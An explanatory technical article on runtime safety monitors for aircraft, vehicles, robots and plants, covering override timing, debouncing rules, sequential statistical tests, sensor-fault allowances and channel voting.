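# Runtime safety monitors and shields: when to override a controller, and how to treat transient and unfamiliar inputs

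## What a runtime monitor does and how it can be wrong

A runtime monitor checks a machine's signals while the machine is working and overrides its controller when it detects danger. Monitors are used in fighter aircraft, cars, spacecraft and robot arms. Engineers add one when they cannot prove beforehand that the main controller will always behave safely, perhaps because that controller is a human, a program too complicated to verify, or a neural network that learned its behaviour from examples. They leave the main controller as it is, build a much simpler component beside it, and concentrate the proof on that component.

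Sensors measure the state of the physical system, meaning its position, speed and anything else that determines where it will go next. The primary controller, which normally runs the system, reads those measurements and proposes a command. The runtime monitor reads them too, usually along with the proposed command, and either lets the command through or blocks it. If it blocks the command, a fallback controller takes over with a simpler, trusted behaviour, such as braking to a halt. The physical system responds, the sensors measure again, and the loop repeats, often many times a second. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the overriding mechanism two aims, in strict order of priority: to keep the system within its safety limits and, where that allows, to keep the actual command as close as possible to the one the primary controller proposed.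 Neither aim depends on how the primary controller works inside, so engineers can replace or retrain it without repeating the safety proof.

In their opening case, the primary controller is a person. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona while turning at nearly 9 g. The aircraft dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the jets had carried since autumn 2014, predicted an impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up. It recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

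Engineers in several fields invented this arrangement independently over the last few decades, so its names overlap confusingly. Hobbs and colleagues call it runtime assurance, and list emergency braking, sandboxing and conflict resolution among its aliases. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, prefer "safety filter" for any automatic process that monitors a system and modifies its intended action to prevent a catastrophic failure. A "shield" in the strict sense is an override component that software computes automatically from a formal specification, a mathematical statement of what the system must and must not do, but the word is also used more loosely. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, review three safety filters, including model predictive shielding, which simulates a fallback manoeuvre before accepting each command. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues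 (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, put shielding and switching together in one runtime assurance layer, and *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) counts some safety filters as one way to achieve runtime assurance. The simplest way to separate the terms is to use "safety filter" for anything that passes safe commands and replaces or adjusts unsafe ones, and to treat a shield as one kind of safety filter.

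### When to override, how long to hold, when to give back

A monitor has to act before the system breaks a safety limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer brake in time. They therefore distinguish the constraint set, which holds every state that breaks no rule at that moment, from the safe set, which holds only the states from which the system can keep obeying the rules indefinitely. If the override switches to one particular fallback, the monitor has to keep the system within the recoverable region, the states from which that fallback can keep it safe.

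Deciding when to override requires a prediction, which can be too cautious even with perfect sensors. According to Kim and colleagues, needless overrides commonly occur because many filters test whether the backup manoeuvre would succeed, not whether the primary controller would have stayed safe without intervention. For example, a pilot flying low along a valley may be in full control of the aircraft even when the standard pull-up would no longer clear the ridge.

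A monitor also needs a rule for when to give control back. An unlatched design returns control to the primary controller as soon as the danger condition clears. If that controller then heads for the limit again, the override switches on and off repeatedly, which is why Hsu and colleagues warn of erratic motion near the boundary. A latched design keeps the override on until a separate release condition is met. For example, Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a path clear of the ground.

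Even once an aircraft is clear of the ground, its pilot may not be fit to take over. The student in the F-16 might still have been unconscious. Hobbs and colleagues list several possible conditions for releasing control from the backup: a fixed time has passed, the system has reached a particular configuration, or a human operator judges that the problem is over. They also distinguish recovery controllers, which return authority as soon as they can, from reversionary controllers, which finish the task themselves after the primary controller has misbehaved. A designer who picks the wrong type can return an aircraft to an unconscious pilot or leave a delivery robot blocking a doorway for hours.

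### False alarms and missed hazards

A false alarm is an override when there is no hazard. A missed hazard is a real hazard that the monitor acts on too late or not at all. These are Type I and Type II errors in statistical testing.

Reducing missed hazards increases false alarms because the sensor readings from safe and dangerous moments overlap. For example, suppose a distance sensor has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, and that an object at 4 m is a hazard while one at 5 m is harmless. If the monitor overrides whenever a reading falls below 4.5 m, it misses about 16% of the hazards and raises a false alarm on about 16% of the harmless objects. Raising the threshold to 5 m cuts the misses to about 2%, but half of the harmless objects then trigger an override. Moving the threshold can't improve both rates, but averaging four independent readings can,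 because it halves the standard deviation of the error. With the threshold back at 4.5 m, both rates fall to about 2%, though the monitor has to wait for three more readings.

The right balance between missed dangers and false alarms depends on how much harm each does. Hobbs and colleagues compare Auto GCAS with a lift. A lift door should almost never fail to detect a person in the way, and reopening unnecessarily does little harm because people can take the stairs. The developers of Auto GCAS ranked its requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. Avoiding interference ranks above preventing collisions because the system can't prevent any collisions if it is switched off, and one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to do that. In a 1995 study, test pilots dived at the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt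 comfortable. The developers concluded from the pilots' behaviour that an automatic pull-up is a nuisance if it begins with 1.5 seconds or more to spare.

If the losses from each kind of error can be estimated, one can also calculate the false-alarm rate above which a monitor is no longer worth having. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) did this for simulated robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The monitors could stop a failing attempt and start again. The break-even false-alarm rate is roughly the odds of failure, p/(1 − p), multiplied by the share of failures the monitor catches and by the ratio of what an early stop saves to what a needless stop wastes. With one of the two robot policies, 66 of 481 runs failed, so the odds were only about 0.16. Even an ideal detector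 that recognised every failure at once could tolerate no more than 2.0–3.3% false alarms, and a simple real monitor tuned to 5% did worse than no monitor at all. These figures apply to a task where a missed failure wastes only time. The tolerable rate is far higher where a missed failure would kill someone, but it still falls as the hazard becomes rarer, because a larger share of overrides will be false.

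*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three separate measures for monitors on machine-learning components. Safety gain is the hazard the monitor removes, residual hazard is the hazard that remains, and availability cost is the useful operation lost by using the monitor.

### Four situations that look alike to a threshold

Suppose a small robot vehicle brakes whenever its range sensor reports something within 4 m, and the reading suddenly falls to 3 m. Four quite different things could have caused the drop, and the reading alone is not enough to tell which one did.

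A low reading may be a brief sensor error, such as a stray reflection that will be gone at the next reading. Electronics also produce brief errors. The chip maker Infineon distinguishes permanent hardware faults from transient ones, which can be caused by particles striking the semiconductor and disappear once the circuit writes a new value. Waiting is the right remedy for these errors. A monitor that acts only after several consecutive low readings, a technique engineers call debouncing, will ignore them.

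A sensor may also be wrong and stay wrong, for example because mud covers its window. Waiting then does a less obvious harm, because the false reading passes every test of persistence and so appears confirmed. Comparing the reading with other information helps. Hobbs and colleagues mention checking that each component still sends its regular "heartbeat" signal and that incoming values lie in a reasonable range. They also warn that with a failed navigation unit, Auto GCAS might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Its requirements therefore forbid an automatic recovery while a supporting subsystem has failed. When a sensor error is lasting, the safe response is sometimes to withhold the override, provided that a competent primary controller is still available.

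A brief reading may also be correct. Suppose a person steps in front of the vehicle and is hidden behind a pillar half a second later. Like the reflection, this produces a transient, a brief departure from the signal's usual course, but the person is still there. Debouncing does the most damage in this case, because a rule that requires eight low readings in a row discards the five it received.

Finally, the sensor may be working perfectly in a situation nobody designed for. For example, the vehicle has only driven on flat floors, and the surface 3 m ahead is a ramp. Further readings will be just as correct, so waiting uses up time without resolving the problem, which is the rule that treats a surface ahead as an obstacle. Engineers call an input out-of-distribution when it is unlike those on which a component was designed, trained or tested.

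Unfamiliar inputs are not always dangerous, either. The ramp may be harmless, while an open stairwell, equally new to the vehicle, is dangerous but gives no close reading. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, make a similar distinction for systems that find the runway in a landing aircraft's camera image. A neural network may cope well with an image unlike its training data and fail on one that resembles them, so they treat detecting unfamiliar inputs and predicting the network's errors as separate tasks for separate monitors. Zheng and colleagues recommend that a perception component report "unknown" or a degraded status in such cases instead of passing on a doubtful answer as fact. This report identifies the problem for the monitor, but someone still has to choose what the vehicle does next.

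A persistence check separates brief signals from lasting ones, so it can do what designers want, which is to tell false signals from true ones, only when errors are brief and hazards last longer.

### The time budget

In cars, the time a monitor can wait before acting is limited by the fault tolerant time interval. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, defines this as the minimum time from the occurrence of a fault to a possible hazardous event. Safety mechanisms have to detect the fault and react within that interval. A Texas Instruments safety manual for one of its microcontrollers notes a similar concept, the "process safety time", in the more general standard IEC 61508. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) says that ISO 26262 requires engineers to divide up the interval but gives very little guidance on how. *Process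 Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) adds that engineers still use subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins.

An obstacle in the road is not a fault in the electronics, but the same reasoning applies. Detection, confirmation, switching and the fallback's own action must all fit in before harm occurs. The time budget runs from the first sign of the hazard to the last moment at which the fallback can still prevent harm, which gives

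detection time + confirmation time + switching time ≤ time budget.

The fallback's action does not appear on the left because it has already shortened the budget on the right.

Suppose the robot vehicle travels at v = 2 m/s, its brakes slow it by a = 1 m/s², and its sensor first registers an obstacle d = 4 m ahead. Braking to a stop takes v²/(2a) = 2 m, so the vehicle can travel the other 2 m at full speed, which gives it 1 second before the brakes must engage. If sensing, computing and engaging the brakes take 0.2 s, then 0.8 s remains for confirmation. At ten readings a second, the monitor can collect 8 samples before it must act.

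It is easy to get this wrong by adding up durations. At a constant 2 m/s the vehicle would reach the obstacle in 2 seconds, and braking also lasts 2 seconds, which seems to leave no time whatever. But a braking vehicle covers ground more slowly, so the sum has to be done in metres:

v × (delay before braking) + v²/(2a) ≤ d.

Eight samples is also the maximum, because the vehicle then stops with its bumper touching the obstacle. Leaving half a metre of clearance takes away a quarter of a second and reduces the maximum to five. Speed matters far more, because the braking distance grows with its square. At 2.5 m/s the vehicle needs 3.125 m to stop, which leaves 0.35 s, enough for only one sample after latency. At 3 m/s it needs 4.5 m and has left the recoverable region before the sensor registers anything. A fixed rule of "eight readings in a row" that just avoids a collision at one speed would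 therefore fail to prevent one at a slightly higher speed.

The deadline depends as much on the fallback as on the hazard. Worn brakes that can decelerate at only 0.7 m/s² shorten it from the original 8 samples to 3. No such formula exists for a robot arm that has fumbled a block, so Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured the deadline by experiment. They saved the simulator's state every few steps and tried different responses from each saved state. When the arm could only carry on as before, 14 of the 66 failed runs had at least one point where the estimated chance of success was at least half. When it could also use a fixed manoeuvre (freeze, release any object it was gripping, draw back, try again), 34 runs did. In other settings, the same manoeuvre lowered the chance of recovery.

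## Debouncing as a statistical test, 1940s to 2026

The robot vehicle has time to collect eight range readings before it must brake, and its monitor needs a rule that turns those readings into one decision. A reading is positive if it indicates a hazard, in this case an object within 4 m, and negative otherwise. Positive readings can be false, so the rule must set how many positive readings are enough. Engineers mostly use one of four counting rules, and each fails on some pattern of readings.

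### Four counting rules

The simplest rule overrides after k positive readings in a row:

positive: c ← c + 1; negative: c ← 0; override when c = k.

One negative reading clears the count, so the rule ignores isolated errors but can indefinitely miss a real hazard if the sensor occasionally drops out. With k = 5, a sensor that repeatedly gives four positive readings and then one negative reports the hazard 80% of the time but never causes an override. Factories used a similar rule in the 1940s to decide when to inspect less. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes H. F. Dodge's sampling plan, in which an inspector checks every item on a production belt until a set number in a row have no defect, then checks only a fraction of them until he finds the next defect. A monitor can likewise use a run of negative readings to decide when to hand back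 control.

A more forgiving rule counts positives among recent readings:

keep the last n readings; override when at least k of them are positive.

A positive reading now counts until n newer ones have replaced it, so a single dropout doesn't erase the earlier positives. Implanted defibrillators count fast heartbeats in much the same way. The rule still never triggers if a sensor keeps giving k − 1 positives per window. For example, "three of the last five" never responds to a repeating pattern of two positives and three negatives. The rule also counts unrelated errors together if they fall within the same half-second.

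An up-down counter replaces the window with a running score:

positive: c ← c + u; negative: c ← max(0, c − d); override when c ≥ h.

Negative readings clear the score gradually. With u = 2 and d = 1, the score tends to climb when more than a third of readings are positive, so a hazard that produces positive readings less often can go unnoticed for a long time. After a burst of errors, the score may still be close to h when the next stray reading arrives, which makes a false alarm more likely.

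Finally, a timer measures duration:

first positive: start the clock; negative: stop and clear it; override when the clock reaches T.

When readings arrive regularly, this is almost the same as counting k positives in a row, and it fails on the same dropouts. Unlike counting, though, it can trigger an override after a single false positive if the sensor then stops reporting, because no negative reading arrives to stop the timer. Two brief spikes can also get through if they coincide with the start and end of a timer and the software ignores the signal in between, as happened on an Airbus A330 in 2008.

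### Fault codes in cars

Car software uses these rules to decide whether to record a fault. AUTOSAR, a partnership of car makers and suppliers, publishes a standard for the software module that does this, the Diagnostic Event Manager. Each component's monitor sends the module provisional reports of "prefailed" or "prepassed". In the counter version, the score rises with each prefailed report and falls with each prepassed one, and the module declares a failure at an upper threshold and a pass at a lower one. The Chinese-language tutorial *DEM诊断事件管理之二* notes that the steps up and down can differ in size and that the thresholds need not be symmetric. According to a reply in the programmers' forum thread *dem debounce mechanism*, the timer version needs only one report to start and then keeps running toward the reported result.

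The AUTOSAR counter can fall below zero. After a long healthy period it sits at the lower threshold, and when a new fault appears it has to climb the whole range before the module declares the fault. An optional "jump-up" setting solves this by moving the counter straight to a chosen value at the first prefailed report. A matching "jump-down" setting discards the accumulated score at the first prepassed report. Setting both jump values to zero turns the counter back into the k-in-a-row rule, with the same weakness to dropouts.

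Debouncing can also happen in several layers. *Error handling and Diagnostic event management DEM* (2022) explains that event debouncing works on top of any debouncing of the raw signal. The module may then confirm a fault only after it has recurred over several operation cycles. AUTOSAR's *Specification of Diagnostic Event Manager* gives switching the ignition on and off as one example of such a cycle, so confirmation can take days. That is acceptable for a record that a mechanic will read later. In an override, delays that each look reasonable can together use up the time available. If a sensor's software waits 0.3 s before it passes on a change and the monitor waits another 0.5 s, the robot vehicle has used all of its 0.8 s.

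A false confirmation can also affect other components, because software that follows the standard marks every component that depends on a failed one as failed too. Other software may then use that status to change how the car behaves. The choice of steps and thresholds therefore matters, but engineers often make it by trial. MathWorks, for instance, provides simulation blocks in which they can adjust these settings over repeated runs and watch the effect, but the settings can also be calculated statistically.

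### Weighing each reading

During the Second World War the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to test a hypothesis while the data are still arriving. His report for the US government's wartime research office was restricted at first, and a library record of Wald's report now carries the note "no longer restricted". Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, published the method, the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT). It gives each reading x a weight according to how much better a hazard would explain it than normal operation would:

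ℓ = log [ P(x if there is a hazard) / P(x if there is none) ].

Suppose that 1% of readings are falsely positive when the way is clear, and that the hazard is a thin pole, which the sensor picks up only half the time. A positive reading then has weight ln(0.5/0.01) = 3.91, and a negative one has weight ln(0.5/0.99) = −0.68. The SPRT adds up the weights and stops as soon as the sum leaves a fixed range:

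declare a hazard at ln[(1 − β)/α]; dismiss it at ln[β/(1 − α)].

Here α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm and β the acceptable chance of a missed hazard. The limits are approximate, because the sum usually jumps a little past them. With α = 0.1% and β = 1%, the limits are 6.9 and −4.6. Two positive readings at the start are enough to declare a hazard, but dismissing one takes seven negatives, because a thin pole often gives negative readings. Wald (1945), in *SEQUENTIAL METHOD OF SAMPLING FOR DECIDING BETWEEN 2 COURSES OF ACTION*, left the investigator free to decide which risks of a wrong decision he could tolerate. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential analysis*, the method considerably reduces the average number of observations, provided that the observations are independent and there are exactly two simple hypotheses.

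The SPRT assumes that the hazard was either there from the first reading or never there. A monitor may run for an hour before a pole appears. If it simply kept adding weights, the sum would by then be thousands below zero, and it would take far too long to climb back. E. S. Page solved this problem in 1954 by stopping the sum from falling below zero. His cumulative sum test, CUSUM, is

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + ℓ(t)); override when S(t) ≥ h.

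This is the up-down counter with justified step sizes. For the thin pole, the upward step should be almost six times the downward one (3.91 against 0.68). If the sensor detected the hazard 90% of the time, the steps would be 4.50 up and 2.29 down, and the ratio would drop to about two.

CUSUM is also the best possible rule in one precise sense. Let γ be the average number of readings before a false alarm when there is no hazard. Gary Lorden proposed in 1971 to compare all the rules that reach a required γ by their worst-case delay:

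the largest value of E[ T − ν + 1, counting zero if T < ν | readings before ν ],

where ν is the first reading affected by the hazard, T is the reading at which the rule raises the alarm, and the maximum covers every possible ν and every possible history before it. *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts* (2012) describes this as the longest average delay, whatever the readings did before the change. For CUSUM the worst history is one that leaves the sum at zero, because any higher starting point shortens the climb.

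Lorden proved that CUSUM comes close to the smallest possible worst-case delay as γ grows very large, which *Beyond boundaries* (2024) calls the first optimality result for this problem. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM reaches the minimum exactly for every γ. According to *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), a threshold of h = log γ guarantees the required γ. The delay is then roughly log γ divided by the average weight of a reading during a hazard, which is 1.61 for the thin pole. At ten readings a second, one false alarm a year means γ = 3.2 × 10⁸ and h = 19.6, so detection takes about 12 readings. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 1.4 readings.

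An up-down counter can detect an obstacle much faster than a rule that counts positives in a row, with fewer false alarms. At ten readings a second with 1% of them independently false, a run of three false positives begins about 0.86 times a day, and a run of five about once in 32 years. Requiring three positives in the last five readings gives about five false alarms a day. Requiring five in a row takes an average of 62 readings, or 6.2 seconds, to detect the thin pole. An up-down counter with steps of 6 and 1 and a threshold of 34 takes about 14 readings and raises false alarms less often than once in 32 years, but it is still too slow for a vehicle that can wait for only eight readings.

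That last problem shows a limit of the theorem, which concerns the average delay, while the time budget is a deadline. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) makes this objection for temporary changes. If detecting a change after it ends is useless, the classical criteria may be wrong, and a designer should look at the probability of detecting the change before it ends. For the same reason, a designer with a fixed deadline should ask how often the rule meets it.

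### Errors that come in bursts

The figure of once in 32 years depends on errors being independent. *Memory Vulnerability* (2018) lists random, independent arrival as a common assumption in models of transient faults in computer memory. That assumption is plausible for memory, since one particle striking a chip does not make the next strike more likely. But a range sensor's errors often have causes that last longer than a tenth of a second, such as a puddle that reflects the beam until the vehicle has passed.

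Suppose 1% of readings are still false, but each false reading has a probability of 0.8 of being followed by another. Bursts then last five readings on average, and about 1,730 of them begin each day. Since 64% of bursts reach a third reading (0.8 × 0.8), runs of three occur about 1,100 times a day instead of 0.86. Runs of five, previously expected once in 32 years, occur about 700 times a day. To get back below one false alarm a day, the monitor would have to wait for 35 positive readings in a row, or 3.5 seconds.

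A test report with only the overall error rate would show 1% in both cases. The usual calculation is invalid when errors come in bursts, so the engineer needs to measure how long runs of errors last before choosing k.

A better rule for combining the readings gives only limited help. As *Change, dependence, and discovery* recounts, T. L. Lai showed in 1998 that CUSUM remains close to optimal for dependent data under certain conditions, but each reading's weight must then depend on the readings before it. For a solid obstacle that the sensor picks up 95% of the time, every positive reading has weight ln(0.95/0.01) = 4.55 if errors are independent, and five in a row pass the threshold of 19.6. If errors come in the bursts just described, the first positive reading after a negative one has weight 6.15, but each further positive has weight only ln(0.95/0.8) = 0.17, because a burst would produce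 it almost as often as an obstacle would. Reaching the same threshold then takes 80 consecutive positives, or eight seconds.

Allowing for some uncertainty about the error rate does not help with bursts either. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) sets the weights for the least favourable error distributions within a given range, which keeps the false-alarm guarantee but adds a limited delay. This covers uncertainty about the distribution of individual readings, but bursts involve dependence between successive readings. A single sensor gives nearly the same readings for a long burst as for a real obstacle. A second sensor that fails for different reasons could distinguish them much sooner.

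### An allowance of errors for each sensor

Park, Ivanov and colleagues (2015), in *Sensor Attack Detection in the Presence of Transient Faults*, used several sensors to separate brief errors from lasting ones. They gave each sensor an allowance defined by three numbers, (ε, e, w). A reading is faulty if it differs from the true value by more than ε, and the sensor may give up to e faulty readings in any w consecutive readings. A GPS receiver that loses its satellites in a tunnel stays within its allowance. A sensor that exceeds its allowance has either a permanent fault or an attacker feeding it false values, and the method treats both cases alike.

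The true value is unknown, so the method compares sensors in pairs. If two readings differ by more than the sum of their ε values, at least one must be faulty. Two sensors within their allowances can disagree in this way at most e₁ + e₂ times within the shorter of their two windows. If they disagree more often, at least one has exceeded its allowance, and the monitor raises an alarm. To identify which sensors are compromised, the monitor must assume a maximum number of them, a. Any sensor that disagrees this often with more than a others must be compromised, because otherwise all of those others would be, which would exceed the maximum.

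If the allowances are right, this reasoning never produces a false alarm. It does not assume that errors are independent, so all e faulty readings may arrive in one burst. Park and colleagues found that real errors cluster. They drove a LandShark, an unmanned ground vehicle, in straight lines at 1 m/s over grass, asphalt and snow for four minutes and recorded its speed ten times a second from a GPS unit and two wheel encoders. With ε set at 0.19 m/s, the GPS needed an allowance of 9 faulty readings in a window of 30, still 9 in a window of 100, and only 10 in a window of 200. Ten errors spread evenly over 200 readings would put only one or two in any window of 30.

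They then tested the method on 17 more runs of about 50 seconds each, adding artificial attacks to one sensor at a time. The older method they compared it with judges each round of readings separately. Each figure is the percentage of checks that raised an alarm.

| Window (readings) | No attack | Constant 0.8 m/s added | Random 0–0.8 m/s added | Attacker who adapts to the other sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
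| Single round (older method) | 0.06 | 62.74 | 4.91 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 99.74 | 36.10 | 0.48 |
| 50 | 0 | 100 | 93.30 | 0 |
| 200 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Longer windows did better in every column except the last. But the zero false alarms come from only about 14 minutes of driving, which would probably not include an error that happens once a day. Longer windows also make the method slower. In the 50-reading version, the GPS had an allowance of 9 and the left encoder 11, so they had to disagree 21 times before the monitor could act, which takes at least 2.1 seconds. In the 200-reading version, it takes at least 4.7 seconds. The robot vehicle could not wait that long to brake, but the method can run in the background and remove untrustworthy sensors before anything urgent happens. Park and colleagues intended it as a filter in front of the software that combines the sensors' readings.

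The last column shows what happens when an attacker knows the other sensors' readings and keeps the false readings close enough to them to avoid detection. *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS* (2020) criticises a transient-fault model of this kind for ignoring attackers who imitate transient faults, and for requiring several sensors that measure the same quantity. A fixed allowance also works poorly for machines with several operating modes, such as a car that moves between motorways and city streets. *Adaptive Transient Fault Model for Sensor Attack Detection* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2016) proposes an adaptive version for such systems.

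### Betting against a safety certificate

A false-alarm guarantee can do without independence even when there is no second sensor to compare, if the monitor tests something more specific than whether readings are positive. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, developed such a method. It tests a barrier certificate, a relative of the barrier functions that many safety filters use. The certificate gives each state x of the system a number B(x), which is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. On average, B must not rise from one step to the next:

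E[ B(next state) | everything so far ] ≤ B(current state).

If this holds and the system starts at B = 0.05, the chance that B ever reaches 1, and so the chance of ever becoming unsafe, is at most 5%. But a certificate a neural network learned from data may be wrong from the start, or stop being true when the machine wears or its surroundings change.

The monitor bets against the certificate with imaginary money. It starts with M = 1 and before each step chooses a stake λ, using only what has happened so far. If B then changes by δ, the money becomes

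M(t) = M(t − 1) × (1 + λδ), with 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1/B so that M never falls below zero.

The bet makes money when B rises and loses it when B falls. If the certificate is valid, B does not rise on average, so no betting strategy can expect a profit. Statisticians call M an e-process. By Jean Ville's 1939 theorem, the chance that M ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α = 5%, the monitor raises the alarm when M, which starts at 1, reaches 20. The monitor can check after every step without increasing the risk of a false alarm, which is why such tests are called "anytime-valid". Wald's running likelihood ratio is also an e-process, but unlike this monitor, it needs a model of the hazard. CUSUM controls the average time between false alarms, while an e-process limits the chance of having any during a run.

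Errors that depend on one another do not weaken this guarantee, because the condition on B already accounts for the whole past. However, the method assumes that the monitor knows the true state. If a burst of sensor errors makes the measured B climb, M can grow even though the machine is safe. Cao and colleagues leave partly observable systems to future work.

The stake affects how quickly the monitor detects a bad certificate, but not whether the guarantee holds. Cao and colleagues raise the stake when B has been rising recently and bet nothing when it has been falling. They discount older changes by 8% per step so that an early fall in B doesn't hide a later rise. Page had kept his sum from falling below a minimum for the same reason.

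Another setting controls how patient the monitor is. A patient monitor requires much stronger evidence early in a run and lowers its threshold to 1/α by the end. This filters out brief disturbances, such as a drone's wobble after take-off, and keeps the guarantee. An impatient monitor starts with a lower threshold and raises it, which weakens the guarantee.

Cao and colleagues simulated 1,000 trajectories from each of 1,000 starting states. When the certificates were valid, with α at 5% and a constant threshold, the adaptive monitor raised false alarms in at most 0.9% of runs from any starting state, well within the guarantee. With an invalid certificate for a two-dimensional oscillator, its alarm rate exceeded 5% from 79% of the starting states, compared with 24% for a simpler monitor that raised the alarm when B itself had grown twentyfold.

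They also tested the monitor on a simulated robot arm controlled by π0.5, a vision-language-action model. They introduced six faults, such as rotating the arm's commands by 180° or pushing its hand with a constant force, and counted a run as unsafe if the arm left a set workspace. When the monitor raised the alarm, the arm stopped and locked its brakes. Without the monitor, 83 of 180 faulty runs were unsafe. That number fell to 19 with an impatient threshold, 40 with a constant one and 65 with a patient one, so filtering out brief disturbances let many more runs become unsafe. In some of the remaining unsafe runs, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps (less than two seconds), before enough evidence had built up to raise the alarm.

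The impatient setting also gives up most of the formal protection against false alarms. Cao and colleagues used α = 10% on the robot arm, and by their theorem the impatient threshold raises the limit on the false-alarm rate to about 27% per run. None of the 30 runs without a fault set off an alarm, which is encouraging, but 30 runs are too few to show that the true rate is low.

The guarantee also doesn't cover every false alarm an operator would care about, because it limits only alarms raised while the certificate is valid, and a certificate can become invalid without any danger. In one benchmark, an added disturbance invalidated the certificate and 47% of runs set off an alarm, but no run became unsafe. Similarly, when a 10-newton force pushed the robot's hand, the monitor stopped 15 of the 30 runs although the arm never left its workspace, and completed tasks fell from 12 to 10.

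## Voting, latching and manual reset in plant protection, 1950s onward

Since the 1950s, engineers have protected nuclear reactors and chemical plants with several sensors that measure the same quantity and vote on whether to shut the plant down. They call the automatic shutdown a trip, and each separate chain of sensor, wiring and electronics that votes a channel. The ordinary plant controls are the primary controller, the voting channels are the runtime monitor, and the shutdown is the fallback. The IEEE (1970) criteria for reactor protection cover everything from the sensors to the input terminals of the devices that carry out the protective action.

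### How channels vote

A channel has probability p of voting for a trip when nothing is wrong, and probability q of failing to vote for one during a real hazard. If both are 1%, a plant with a single channel has a 1% chance of a spurious trip and a 1% chance of a missed one.

In a one-of-two arrangement, either channel can trip the plant. A hazard gets through only if both are silent, but the plant keeps running normally only if neither gives a false vote:

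spurious: 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p² = 1.99%; missed: q² = 0.01%.

In a two-of-three arrangement, at least two channels have to be wrong in the same way. There are three possible pairs, plus the case in which all three are wrong:

spurious: 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³ ≈ 0.03%; missed: 3q² − 2q³ ≈ 0.03%.

Two-of-three voting therefore cuts both missed and spurious trips by a factor of more than 30, while one-of-two voting cuts missed trips a hundredfold but doubles spurious trips. Lundteigen and Rausand give the general rule in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*. A system that needs k out of n votes to trip can tolerate n − k channels that fail to vote and k − 1 false votes.

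| Votes needed | Silent channels tolerated | False votes tolerated | Spurious trip | Missed trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0 | 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 of 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 2 of 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.06% | 0.0004% |

A fourth channel is also useful during maintenance. If a technician disconnects one channel of a two-of-three system and the system counts it as not voting to trip, the remaining channels use two-of-two voting, with a 2% chance of a missed trip. If the system counts it as a vote to trip, they use one-of-two voting, with a 2% chance of a spurious trip. A two-of-four system that loses a channel and counts it as not voting to trip still has two-of-three voting.

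Plants run continuously, so their operators usually want to know the number of spurious trips per year. Suppose each channel develops a lasting false vote once in ten years, so λ = 0.1 per year, and technicians take an average time r to find and repair it. The first false vote among three channels arrives at a rate of 3λ. It leads to a trip only if one of the other two fails before the repair, which has a probability of about 2λr. The rate of spurious trips is therefore

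3λ × 2λr = 6λ²r.

If repairs take one day, that is one spurious trip about every 6,000 years. If false votes go unnoticed for a year, the same formula gives one about every 17 years. Most of the benefit of voting comes from repairing the first fault before a second one occurs.

Sensor voting also cannot prevent spurious trips caused by other parts of the system. Lundteigen and Rausand describe a pipeline protected by four pressure transmitters with two-of-four voting and by two shutdown valves in series. Either valve can stop the flow, so the valves form a one-of-two arrangement. The spurious trip rates of the sensors, the logic and the valves add up. If each valve closes by mistake once in 50 years, the valves alone stop the pipeline about once in 25 years.

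### Failures with a shared cause

All of these figures assume that channels fail independently, but a technician who miscalibrates one transmitter may miscalibrate all three in the same afternoon. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The usual way to model it is to split each channel's failures into a fraction β that strikes every channel at once and a remainder that strikes one channel at a time. For two-of-three voting, the chance of a missed trip becomes approximately

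βq + 3[(1 − β)q]².

Voting reduces only the second term. With q = 1% and β = 15%, shared failures alone contribute 0.15%, so two-of-three voting misses 0.17% of trips instead of 0.03%. The increase is larger for one-of-two voting, from 0.01% to 0.16%. Adding channels hardly helps. If failures are independent, going from two-of-three to two-of-four makes missed trips 75 times rarer, but with β at 15% it only lowers them from 0.17% to 0.15%.

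In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) estimated β by reviewing about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and discussing the failures with staff. For transmitters that measure level, pressure, temperature or flow, they recommended a β of 15%, compared with 6% in the industry's 2013 data handbook. In the two-of-three example, that change alone nearly doubles the chance of a missed trip, from 0.09% to 0.17%. For other equipment, they recommended values from 11% for pressure safety valves to 20% for fire dampers, while the handbook gave 5% for both. They concluded that earlier reliability predictions may have been too optimistic.

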